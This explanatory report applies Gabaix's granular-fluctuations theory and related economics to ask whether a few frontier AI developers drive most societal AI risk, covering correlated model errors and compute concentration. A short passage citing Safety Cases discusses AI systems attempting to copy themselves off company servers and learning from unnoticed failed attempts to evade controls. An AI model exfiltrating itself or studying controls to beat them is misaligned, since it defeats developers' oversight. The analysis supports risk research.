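# Do a few frontier AI firms account for most of society's risk from AI?

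## What the question means and how risks from many developers add up

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which people, businesses and governments around the world use for writing, programming, research and much else. Some of the resulting harms are everyday, such as a wrong answer about a medicine or a scam letter with flawless grammar. Others have not happened but would be enormous, such as an epidemic started by a terrorist group using a model's advice. Because so few companies develop so much of the technology, the amount of harm society suffers might seem to depend largely on their individual decisions, such as which model to release, how long to test it and what to do when something goes wrong.

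The idea has a precedent in economics, where Gabaix (2011) argued in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that chance events at a few very large firms can move a whole country's output. Expert opinion on AI points in a similar direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, and they gave primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But responsibility differs from influence, because a regulator can hold every developer responsible for a danger that no single developer can reduce by much. How much one firm's choices matter depends on how its harms combine with everyone else's.

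### The firms

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that five American developers had the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, maker of Grok). The list is shorter when based on capability, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

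China has many more contenders. Gul names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, among others. Newcomers also arrive fast. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and by the end of the month had a model in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. China is also a major source of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open, with the open models about four months behind on average. The lag is longer for hacking ability. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

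Cloud owners and deployers also affect the risk. Cloud owners hold the data centers. The five largest, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, and Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Deployers are the organizations that use a finished model in their work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it or a hospital that has it summarize records. One company can be a developer, a cloud owner and a deployer at once. Google trains Gemini, rents chips to its competitor Anthropic, and builds AI into its own search engine.

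### Expected harm, variability and two kinds of shock

Aggregate societal risk is the expected size and variability of the total harm from AI, across everyone who builds, supplies or uses it. Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of the harm in every possible outcome over a period such as a year. Variability is how far the actual total is likely to be from that average, usually measured by the standard deviation. Two risks can have the same expected harm but different variability. For example, a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected harm of $1 billion, but the standard deviation is zero for the first and about $10 billion for the second.

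A firm-specific shock, which economists call an "idiosyncratic shock", is a change that comes from events or decisions inside one firm and that its rivals do not share. Examples are a botched model update and a chief executive's decision to skip a month of testing. A common shock, such as a jump in chip prices or pressure from investors to release sooner, hits many firms at once. Gabaix draws a similar line, counting inflation, wars and government policy as common shocks, and strikes, product launches and research departments' decisions as firm-specific ones. Whether a few firms' choices determine society's harm therefore depends largely on how much of that harm is firm-specific and whether that part averages out across firms.

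How risks from many developers add up depends on the type of harm. When the total is the sum of many small harms, adding firms makes it less variable. When a single failure at any firm is enough to cause the harm, adding firms raises the risk. Adding firms makes little difference when they would all fail from the same cause.

### Many small harms that sum

Wrong answers, fraudulent messages and biased hiring decisions occur in great numbers, each doing limited damage. Society's loss is their sum. Suppose that N firms account for shares s₁, s₂ and so on of that loss, and that each firm's own harm swings from year to year with a standard deviation of σ percent, independently of the others. Variances of independent quantities add, and each firm's variance enters with its share squared. Taking the square root at the end gives Gabaix's result:

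standard deviation of the total = σ × h, where h = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

h measures concentration. It is 1 for a single firm and 1/√N for N equal firms, or 0.45 for five firms and 0.14 for fifty. If σ is 30%, the total varies by about 13% with five equal firms and about 4% with fifty, because bad years at some firms offset good years at others. Expected harm stays the same if the same amount of use is spread over more firms and they are no more careless on average.

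Counting firms can mislead, though. If one of fifty firms causes half of the harm and the other forty-nine split the rest evenly, h is 0.51, higher than for five equal firms, and the big firm alone accounts for 98% of the variance. Similar arithmetic underlies Gabaix's "granular hypothesis" that shocks to the largest firms explain much of the variation in total output. Where harms from AI sum, a few firms dominate the risk to the extent that their shares of the harm dominate. Compute, revenue and numbers of users are only stand-ins for those shares.

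The formula also assumes that large firms have percentage swings as big as those of small firms. Gabaix defends this by arguing that if Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, the new ones would share Walmart's problems, so its percentage swings would be as large as before. The assumption probably fits software better than supermarkets, because one faulty update can reach every user of a model within days.

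A more awkward problem is that a scammer refused by one chatbot can try another. When that happens, a firm responsible for 30% of the harm could eliminate its own contribution and still lower the total by less than 30%. Where users can easily switch, a firm's share is an upper limit on how much its caution can reduce total harm. The share is a better guide to the harm from a firm's mistakes, because most people affected by a bad update were not seeking the harmful behavior it introduced.

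### One failure anywhere

Some harms do not build up from small pieces. If one laboratory loses control of a very capable model, or one release supplies the missing step for a biological weapon, the catastrophe happens however careful the other developers were. Let p be the yearly probability that a given firm causes such an event. If the firms are independent, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

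1 − (1 − p)^N

If each firm independently has a 1% chance a year of causing the event, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% with five firms and 39.5% with fifty. Expected harm grows eightfold, and the standard deviation of harm rises from 0.22 to 0.49 of the damage the event would do. Gul counts China's large number of AI firms as a national strength, because one or two can make serious mistakes without the country losing its place at the frontier. For this kind of harm, though, adding firms increases the risk, because each one could cause the event.

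In the formula, total risk depends on each firm's own p, not its market share, and one careless firm can raise the total far more than one careful firm can lower it. If five firms each have a 1% risk, the total is 4.9%. It falls to 3.9% if one firm eliminates its risk, but rises to 23% if that firm's risk grows to 20%. So the firm with the most influence on the total is the least careful one whose models are capable enough to do the damage, and it may be small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point, using DeepSeek as an example of how a small organization can build a hugely influential and potentially risky model.

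N stays small for a while because it counts only firms whose models can cause the event, and the leading developers reach that capability first. But other developers are only about four to seven months behind, so N soon grows. Once a dangerous model is open-weight, anyone with the hardware to run it can also cause the event.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call the formula naive when it is applied to the many AI systems that a single developer runs, chiefly because people react to near misses. A developer that catches one system trying to copy itself off the company's servers will tighten its controls on all similar systems. In their extreme example, the developer shuts everything down after the first attempt it catches. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4% chance of being caught. The chance that a success comes before a catch is then 1/(1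 + 4), or 20%, even with unlimited attempts, whereas the naive formula approaches 100% as attempts accumulate. They add that a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time, which would raise the risk.

Near misses do less to limit risk between rival firms, because they help only if the firm that had the near miss tells the others and they act on the news.

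Total risk also depends on whether p stays the same when N changes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all. In one version, each laboratory adds a fixed hazard at a given speed of research, as in the worked numbers above, and total risk rises with every laboratory added in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one to five laboratories. In the other, the laboratories divide a given hazard among themselves. Ten times as many firms would then each carry a tenth of the risk, and total risk would stay about the same. For example, fifty firms at 0.1% give 4.9%, as do five at 1%.

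Dividing the hazard among laboratories makes sense if the danger depends on the total amount of risky research, while a fixed hazard per laboratory fits better if every new frontier project brings its own chance of a security lapse or a training run gone wrong. Gan does not estimate which assumption is closer to the truth, and this is probably the biggest open question in the calculation.

Even if the hazard is divided among firms, the number of firms still matters, because competition changes how they behave. In Gan's model, each added laboratory means one more rival to beat and a smaller share of the danger for each laboratory to count as its own, so all of them put more computing power into speed. Between the time AI automates programming and the time it surpasses human scientists, the model's probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or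 five. These are not estimates of actual risk. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The useful result is that more competition raises the risk, and even that assumes slower research gives safety work time to catch up.

### A cause that every firm shares

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone discovers a trick that defeats the safeguards of every model. The risk from such a discovery is the same whether there are five firms or fifty.

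There is fairly good evidence that models from different companies fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The problem is therefore unlikely to fade as models improve.

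Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer uses a model to rank the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, the share of applicants rejected by all n employers would be 0.75^n, or 0.3% with twenty employers. When each of the twenty used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Part of that gap is legitimate, since accurate rankings should all place unsuitable applicants low. The rest arises because the models share mistakes, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by the others.

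The formula for summed harms can include correlation. If every pair of firms has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)h²), which never falls below σ√ρ however many firms there are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. At ρ = 0.75, the multiplier on σ is 0.89 for five equal firms and 0.87 for fifty, so the tenfold increase barely reduces the standard deviation. Forecasting errors are only a rough proxy for yearly harm, which also depends on each company's safeguards and customers, and the correlation between firms' harms may be much lower. But even at ρ = 0.25, the multiplier for fifty firms is 0.51, compared with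 0.14 if they were independent.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model of how economies come to rely on AI, goes further and treats AI failure as a risk that society cannot insure against by using AI from many firms. In that model, each period without a visible failure lowers people's sense of the risk and leads them to rely on AI more, so the eventual loss is larger. Correlated errors also undermine a common safeguard, using one company's model to check another's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) singles out such layered defenses because their reliability depends on the layers failing under different conditions.

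When risks from several developers have the same cause, no single developer has much influence over them. Whoever controls the cause does, and that might be a regulator, a cloud owner whose data centers serve several developers, or investors who push all of them toward the same release date.

Sometimes, though, the shared cause is one firm's product. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that finance, health care and other critical sectors could suffer systemic failures if many organizations rely on a few general-purpose models and one of them has a fault. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, its fault is a common shock to all of them, so their number does not reduce the risk. Among developers, the fault is a firm-specific shock that better testing at one company might have prevented, so that company's choices matter about as much as a single firm's ever can.

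### Sorting actual harms

Each of the usual categories of AI risk includes risks that add up in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues, following the *International AI Safety Report*, divide the risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Malicious use includes voice-cloning scams, whose harms sum, and biological attacks, where one success is enough. Malfunction includes false statements and bias, whose harms also sum, and loss of control over a model, where one occurrence is enough. Systemic risk includes single points of failure, and also disruption of the labor market, which would come more from the general adoption of AI than from a decision at any one company.

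Whether a few firms account for most of the risk depends on the kind of risk. For scams and false statements, the answer depends on the largest developers' market shares and how easily users can switch to another developer. For loss of control or a biological attack, a developer with 2% of the market can matter as much as one with 40% if its models are good enough. When failures have a common cause, that cause often lies outside the developers, unless it is a model that everyone else has built on.

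## Large firms and the business cycle: Gabaix's finding

Gabaix showed that shocks to individual firms need not cancel out across a national economy when some firms are very large. Economists had long reasoned that one company's strike would be offset by another's unexpectedly good year, so they looked for the causes of booms and recessions in events that hit every firm, such as wars, oil prices and interest rates. Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, traces this argument to Robert Lucas, who concluded in 1977 that firm-specific shocks "wash out" in the total. Economists still disagree about how much of the business cycle very large firms cause.

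### Why the shocks do not average out

In an economy of N firms, total growth in a year is the sum of each firm's growth multiplied by its share of output. A firm with 2% of output that grows by 10% adds 0.2 percentage points. If the firms' growth rates are independent and all have standard deviation σ, total growth has a standard deviation of σ × h, where h is the concentration measure from the previous section, or 1/√N for N equal firms. Gabaix takes an economy of a million equal firms, each with a volatility (standard deviation of yearly growth) of 12%:

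12% × 1/√1,000,000 = 0.012% a year

Output varies by around 1% a year, some eighty times as much as shocks to individual firms would cause if all firms were the same size. If they were, economists could safely ignore shocks to any one of them.

Real firms differ greatly in size. Yeh counts about 5.25 million American firms with employees in 2017, and the largest 1,300 or so provided 28.5% of the jobs. Firm sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the share of firms larger than x falls as x to the power −ζ. When ζ is 1, which is Zipf's law, firms ten times as large are ten times as rare. In 2001, the economist Robert Axtell used census data to estimate ζ for American firms at 1.059, give or take 0.054, which is very close to Zipf's law.

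To see what this does to the averaging, rank the firms by size. Under Zipf's law, if the smallest firm has size 1, the largest of N firms typically has a size of about N, the next N/2, the next N/3, and so on. Total output is then N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), and for large N the sum in brackets is close to ln N, the natural logarithm of N. So the largest firm's share is about 1/ln N, or 7% in an economy of a million firms. Squaring the shares, adding them and taking the root gives

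h ≈ (1/ln N) × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

The sum under the root stays below 1.65 however many firms it includes, so h falls only as fast as 1/ln N. Going from a million firms to a hundred million cuts 1/√N by 90% but 1/ln N by only 25%. New small firms do little to average out the shocks to individual firms, because a bigger economy also tends to have larger top firms.

Under the central limit theorem, the volatility of an average falls as 1/√N, but this requires firm sizes to have a finite variance. Under a power law, the variance is finite only if ζ is above 2. If ζ is between 1 and 2, volatility falls as 1/N^(1 − 1/ζ). At Axtell's estimate of 1.059, a hundredfold increase in the number of firms would lower volatility by 23%, so the result doesn't depend on ζ being exactly 1. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms under Zipf's law, the median h was 12%, compared with 0.1% for equal firms.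 With that h and 12% volatility per firm, total output would vary by 1.4% a year.

### The American numbers, and Nokia

For the United States, Gabaix could calculate h from actual sales, and got 5.3% for 2008. Each firm's share in this calculation is its sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP). The shares add up to more than 1 because some output is counted more than once. For example, the steel in a car counts in both the steelmaker's sales and the carmaker's. Hulten's theorem justifies using these shares anyway. If a firm with sales worth 2% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by 0.02%, whoever the firm's suppliers and customers are.

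The 12% comes from yearly growth in sales per employee at the 100 largest American firms. The average correlation between these firms' growth rates was only 0.023, so Gabaix concluded that most of the variation was their own. Multiplying gives

12% × 5.3% ≈ 0.63% a year

This is the volatility of productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. GDP is more volatile, because firms also hire and invest more when productivity rises. Gabaix averages three standard estimates of this amplification to get a multiplier of 2.6, which brings the volatility of GDP to 1.7%, about the size of actual business cycles. The match is imprecise, because the three estimates range from 1.5 to 4.5, which would put GDP volatility anywhere from about 1% to 2.9%.

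The effect should be stronger in smaller countries. Gabaix gives the example of Finland, where the phone maker Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of GDP growth in 2000. In 2003 Nokia's worldwide sales equaled 26% of Finnish GDP, which alone would make Finland's h at least 26%, about five times the American value. Worldwide sales overstate Nokia's weight in Finland because much of the activity behind them took place abroad, but a bad year at Nokia clearly affected the whole Finnish economy.

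### The granular residual

The calculation so far establishes only that firm-specific shocks could be big enough to matter. To test whether they lie behind actual good and bad years, Gabaix constructed a yearly figure called the granular residual. It is the sum, over the 100 largest firms, of

(firm's sales last year ÷ GDP last year) × (firm's growth this year − average growth of the group)

Growth again means growth in sales per employee. Subtracting the average should remove common shocks. Gabaix explains why with an example from the economist Olivier Blanchard. Suppose one firm makes half of a country's output and a million tiny firms make the rest. GDP grows by 3%, the big firm by 6%, and the small firms by nothing on average. If a common shock had lifted every firm's growth by 3%, bad luck would have to have cut the small firms' growth by an average of 3 percentage points, which is almost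 impossible with a million firms. More likely, there was no common shock and the big firm had a very good year.

Gabaix then compared the residual with growth in American GDP per head from 1952 to 2008, leaving out oil, energy and financial firms. The residuals of the current year and the two before it accounted for 35% of the variance in growth. When he subtracted the average for each firm's own industry, the figure was 48%. Gabaix sums up the evidence as "about one-third", whereas the share should have been close to zero if only common shocks mattered.

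Residuals from the previous two years also helped forecast growth, accounting on their own for 18.5% of its variance, compared with 10.9% for oil and monetary policy shocks together. This makes it harder to argue that the economy was driving the firms rather than the reverse, although firms do react to conditions they expect.

Known events help explain the residual in some years. In 1970 General Motors (GM) had a ten-week strike. Its sales per worker fell by 17.9% while its industry's rose by 2.6%. GM's sales the year before had been worth 2.47% of GDP, so the strike lowered the residual by about half a percent of GDP. In the regressions GDP moves roughly three times as much as the residual, so the strike would account for about 1.5 of the 3 percentage points by which growth fell short that year.

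Subtracting an average removes a common shock only if the shock affects all the firms about equally, or in a way the researcher can control for. In one of Gabaix's own examples, GM's sales per worker fell again in 1974, this time because oil prices had jumped and its cars used a lot of fuel. The jump in oil prices was a common shock, and only GM's heavy exposure to it was specific to the firm, but the whole gap between GM and its industry counts toward the residual. Controlling for size and industry made little difference to Gabaix's results, and he still called them provisional.

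### Are the giants steadier?

The formula σ × h gives every firm the same percentage volatility. If a large firm were instead a bundle of independent small ones, its volatility would fall with the square root of its size, and a firm a thousand times as large would be about 32 times as steady. Data on listed American companies fall between these two cases. Gabaix discusses an estimate in which volatility falls as size to the power −1/6, and Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, put the power at about −0.2. At those rates, a firm a thousand times as large would be three or four times as steady. Gabaix suspected that such data overstate how much volatility falls with size, because small companies that list on a stock exchange are probably more volatile than other small companies.

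Yeh used confidential census records of every American employer and found that volatility falls steeply with firm size. In simulations, firm-specific shocks explained about 35% of American fluctuations when all firms were equally volatile, but 15% when volatility fell with size as it does in the data. The 2021 article called 15% the most that such shocks could explain, whereas the journal version, *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (Yeh 2025), calls it a lower bound. Under either interpretation, common shocks could still explain much of the fluctuations.

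There are two replies to this. Gabaix's 12% already comes from the 100 largest firms and is far below the 40% or so typical of listed companies, so the dispute is about how steady the biggest of the big are. For the very largest corporations, Moran and colleagues found that volatility declines even more slowly than their −0.2. (They also reject "granular" models of firm growth, but the models in question treat each firm as a collection of sub-units of unequal size. They don't test whether large firms move the economy.)

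The other reply is that the regression doesn't assume firms are equally volatile. It uses each firm's actual growth, so if the largest firms are steady, the granular residual is already small. Yeh's finding therefore weakens the calculation from 12% and 5.3% much more than it weakens the regression. The regression's main problem is still that it can mistake common shocks for firm-specific ones.

### France and Japan

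The French data are better suited to separating the two kinds of shock. *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Méjean, 2014) uses the sales of all French firms from 1990 to 2007, broken down by destination country. It treats growth shared by every firm in the same industry and market as common, and the rest as specific to the firm. The standard deviation of the firm-specific contribution was 80% of the standard deviation of total sales growth, and that of the common contribution was 53%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because standard deviations don't add the way variances do. The corresponding ratios of variances are 64% and 28%.

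Firms play a much larger role here than in the American estimates, but only part of it comes from their size. Some of the firm-specific variance comes directly from each firm's own swings, weighted by squared share as in h. The rest arises because firms' shocks move together, which di Giovanni and colleagues attribute at least partly to firms buying from one another. Such links mattered about three times as much as the direct effect. Carvalho and Grassi (2017), in *Large Firm Dynamics and the Business Cycle*, calculate from these results that shocks to large firms directly account for about 20% of French volatility, not far from Yeh's 15% for the United States.

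To check whether the shared movement was just a common shock that hit some firms harder than others, di Giovanni and colleagues let the response to common shocks vary with a firm's size, age, export orientation and access to capital markets, among other things. The firm-specific part remained large. It was also larger in concentrated industries, such as transport and motor vehicles, than in less concentrated ones, such as publishing, as the formula with h predicts. However, large firms also pass on shocks that start elsewhere. *Foreign Shocks as Granular Fluctuations* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean, 2018) describes the largest French firms as the main channel through which foreign shocks reach France.

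The effect of a shock to a large firm also depends on how much of the lost output its rivals can replace. If a strike stops GM, Ford can sell more cars, and total output may hardly change. In Carvalho and Grassi's model, firms enter, grow, shrink and close, and the only shocks are to individual firms. The largest firm is so much more productive than its nearest competitor that the competitor can replace little of the lost output before its own costs rise. Output in the model fluctuates 26% as much as in the data, and productivity 17% as much.

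Arata (2020), in *The Role of Granularity in the Variance and Tail Probability of Aggregate Output*, reaches a more skeptical conclusion for Japan, using the sales of more than a million firms in 2017. If each firm's volatility is 6% a quarter (12% a year), firm-specific shocks would make GDP growth vary by 0.32% a quarter. The observed figure is 1.37%, or 0.80% on a measure that gives less weight to extreme quarters, so these shocks produce about a quarter to two-fifths of normal variation. Toyota, the largest firm, accounts for 17% of the variance from these shocks.

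Firm-specific shocks do almost nothing to explain deep recessions, though. Arata estimates that Japanese GDP falls by more than 2% in 3.27% of quarters, or about once in eight years. Firm-specific shocks alone would cause such a fall in fewer than 0.01% of quarters. Toyota's weight in the calculation is about 2.2% of GDP, so it would have to lose more than half of its productivity within three months to cause a fall that large. Firm-specific shocks could explain more deep recessions if extreme shocks were much more common than Arata assumes, but those shocks would have to be very extreme.

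### Distorted sizes and overlapping shocks

The h in all these calculations depends partly on policy. Taxes, employment rules and subsidies for small businesses tend to hold back the most productive firms more than the rest, which keeps the largest firms smaller than they would otherwise be. In a model that Ifergane (2026) fits to the United States in *Concentrated Risk*, firm-specific shocks give productivity a volatility of 0.38% a year, compared with about 1% in the data. Without the policy distortions, the most productive firms would grow, h would rise, and the volatility from these shocks would reach 0.65%. The distortions therefore remove 42% of the volatility that firm-specific shocks would otherwise cause, but they also lower average output. Ifergane argues that a planner who dislikes risk would accept some of that loss in exchange for stability.

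The published shares are hard to compare because they use different measures. Ifergane's volatility of 0.38% out of 1%, for example, is 38% of the standard deviation but only 14% of the variance. Gabaix's one-third is a share of variance, while Carvalho and Grassi's 26% is a ratio of standard deviations and would be about 7% as a share of variance.

The calculations from firm volatility and h assume that the economy finishes adjusting to one round of shocks before the next arrives. The newest challenge, Mandel and Veetil's *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026), drops this assumption. When a carmaker cuts production, its suppliers cut back over the following months, and then their suppliers do too. If the carmaker recovers in the meantime, suppliers start reversing their cuts before completing them, so successive shocks partly cancel. In their model, this overlap shrinks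 the effect of firm-specific shocks by a factor of about three to seven. This lowers an earlier estimate of how much observed American volatility such shocks cause, measured in standard deviations, from 10% to 33% down to about 1.5% to 12%.

Mandel and Veetil present this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Earlier models of shocks traveling through supply networks had found the opposite, that slow adjustment makes firm-specific shocks matter more. Mandel and Veetil attribute the disagreement to two differences. Firms in the earlier models can accumulate unsold stock, while firms in their model cannot. The earlier work also measured swings in the level of output, while Mandel and Veetil measure swings in its growth. This matters because when shocks linger, output moves further from its trend but changes less from year to year.

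The criticism applies mainly to estimates that start from firm volatility and h. The French study used actual changes in sales, which already reflect any canceling. Firm-specific shocks to large companies probably explain a real but minor part of ordinary fluctuations in a big, rich economy, and a larger part in a small economy with one very large firm, such as Finland with Nokia. They probably explain very little of a severe recession.

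### From output to harm

The arithmetic of h applies to AI wherever harms add up across firms and firms' bad years are independent. The power law matters less for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Five firms have an h of at least 0.45 even if they are all the same size, while a million firms can have a high h only if their sizes are very unequal. The objection about slow adjustment is also somewhat weaker for AI, since a faulty model update harms users directly rather than through a chain of suppliers.

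However, Gabaix's theorem is about variability, and h doesn't affect the average. In the earlier fifty-firm example, if a regulator made the firm that caused half of the harm perfectly safe, the yearly total would become very predictable, but half of the expected harm would remain. For scams and false statements, the expected total probably matters most. There is also a trade-off similar to Ifergane's, because shifting users from the largest developers to smaller ones would lower h but raise expected harm if the smaller ones were less careful.

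It is also less plausible to assume that firms are independent in the case of AI. The growth rates of America's largest firms had a correlation of only 0.023, and the harms from different AI developers are probably more correlated, given how often their models make the same mistakes. AI developers train similar systems and face many of the same attackers, whereas carmakers and supermarkets share little besides the economy they operate in.

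Weighting AI firms in the formula is also difficult. Hulten's theorem gives economists a reason to weight firms by sales, but no similar result links an AI company's sales to the harm it causes. A developer that earns billions from programming tools for banks may do less damage than a small one whose companion chatbot is popular with lonely teenagers. A company that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from it, even if criminals use it to cause harm.

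The theory also describes ordinary ups and downs, whereas much of the worry about AI is about catastrophes. An earlier version of *Concentrated Risk* (Ifergane, 2025) excludes catastrophes such as the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 recession, and calls the shocks it studies "garden-variety fluctuations".

Arata offers a way to extend the theory to extreme events. Suppose the probability that a firm has a shock larger than x falls as x to the power −β, so that a smaller β means more frequent extremes. Then a very bad total almost always comes from a single firm, and a firm with share s is (s/s₁)^β times as likely to be the cause as the largest firm, whose share is s₁. Take one large developer and a hundred others, each a tenth of its size. If β is 3, each small developer is a thousandth as likely as the large one to cause an extreme outcome, and the large one causes 91% of them. If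 β is 2, the large one causes half, and if β is 1, only 9%. As β approaches zero, every firm becomes equally likely to be the cause, as in the earlier case where one failure anywhere is enough.

So the more AI risk consists of rare disasters, the less we can learn from h about who causes it. When β is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and σ × h has no meaning. Too few large AI incidents have occurred to estimate β with any confidence.

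Researchers also cannot simply calculate a granular residual for AI harm. With five developers of equal size, the deviations from the group's average always sum to zero, so the residual would be zero every year, even if one developer had caused a disaster. Gabaix suggested that events with known dates, such as the start of a strike or a product launch, would separate firm-specific shocks from common ones better than yearly figures do. With so few frontier developers, studying such events one at a time is more promising.

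## How much of AI's compute, revenue and use a few firms hold

The formula for summed harms requires each firm's share of the harm from AI. Shares of the industry's computing capacity (compute), revenue, users and output can serve as proxies, but they differ considerably. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, although ChatGPT has more than four times as many users as Claude. The five developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, while two of them have sales equal to more than half of customer spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code.

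### Compute owned and compute used

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI computing capacity by tracking who acquires chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It measures each chip in H100-equivalents, comparing its rated number of 8-bit operations per second with that of an Nvidia H100. By this measure, it estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of capacity rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

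If the five had equal shares of that 71%, h would be 0.32. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google at about a quarter of the world total and Meta at about a tenth, which leaves roughly 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If none of those three owns more than Google, h for the five is between 0.34 and 0.38.

Owners rent out much of this capacity, so the figures for use are quite different from those for ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column is based on the assumption that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide.

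| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.8% |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling. This gives 1.74 million chips, close to the 1.64 million calculated separately from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025.

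Anthropic's figure is less certain. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. These numbers can both be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its chips, many of them designed by Amazon and Google, were cheaper than Nvidia's. Compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is hard to separate from the rest of their parent companies' compute. Both parents also use AI chips to target advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

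The world total is uncertain too. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, only 12 million were, and the share is 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half. With 16 million, the concentration measure is

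h ≈ √(0.109² + 0.099² + 0.074² + 0.062² + 0.038²) ≈ 0.18

With 12 million, h is 0.24. About 31 equal firms would have an h of 0.18. If all five developers were at the top of their ranges, h would be 0.26, and if all were at the bottom, it would be 0.12.

The value is low because of everyone else's share of the chips, not because of differences among the five firms. The five alone have an h of 0.47, barely above the 0.45 that five equal firms would have. Epoch AI hasn't broken down how everyone else uses their chips, but the users probably include less prominent language model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Some of this work has little to do with the risks people usually associate with frontier AI, so 0.18 probably understates concentration among general-purpose models.

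The shares may also change quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naive illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and each year their compute quadruples while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third every year, double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the two firms split that 80% equally, h would be at least 0.57.

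Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, because the supply of compute is limited. Annual spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Once the two firms had taken over most of the compute that others use today, they could grow only as fast as the industry produced chips. Developers also rent compute to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

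### Revenue

AI start-ups usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. According to The Decoder, OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic does the same except for monthly subscriptions, which it multiplies by 12. No accounting standard defines the measure. Some companies extrapolate from a single day, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

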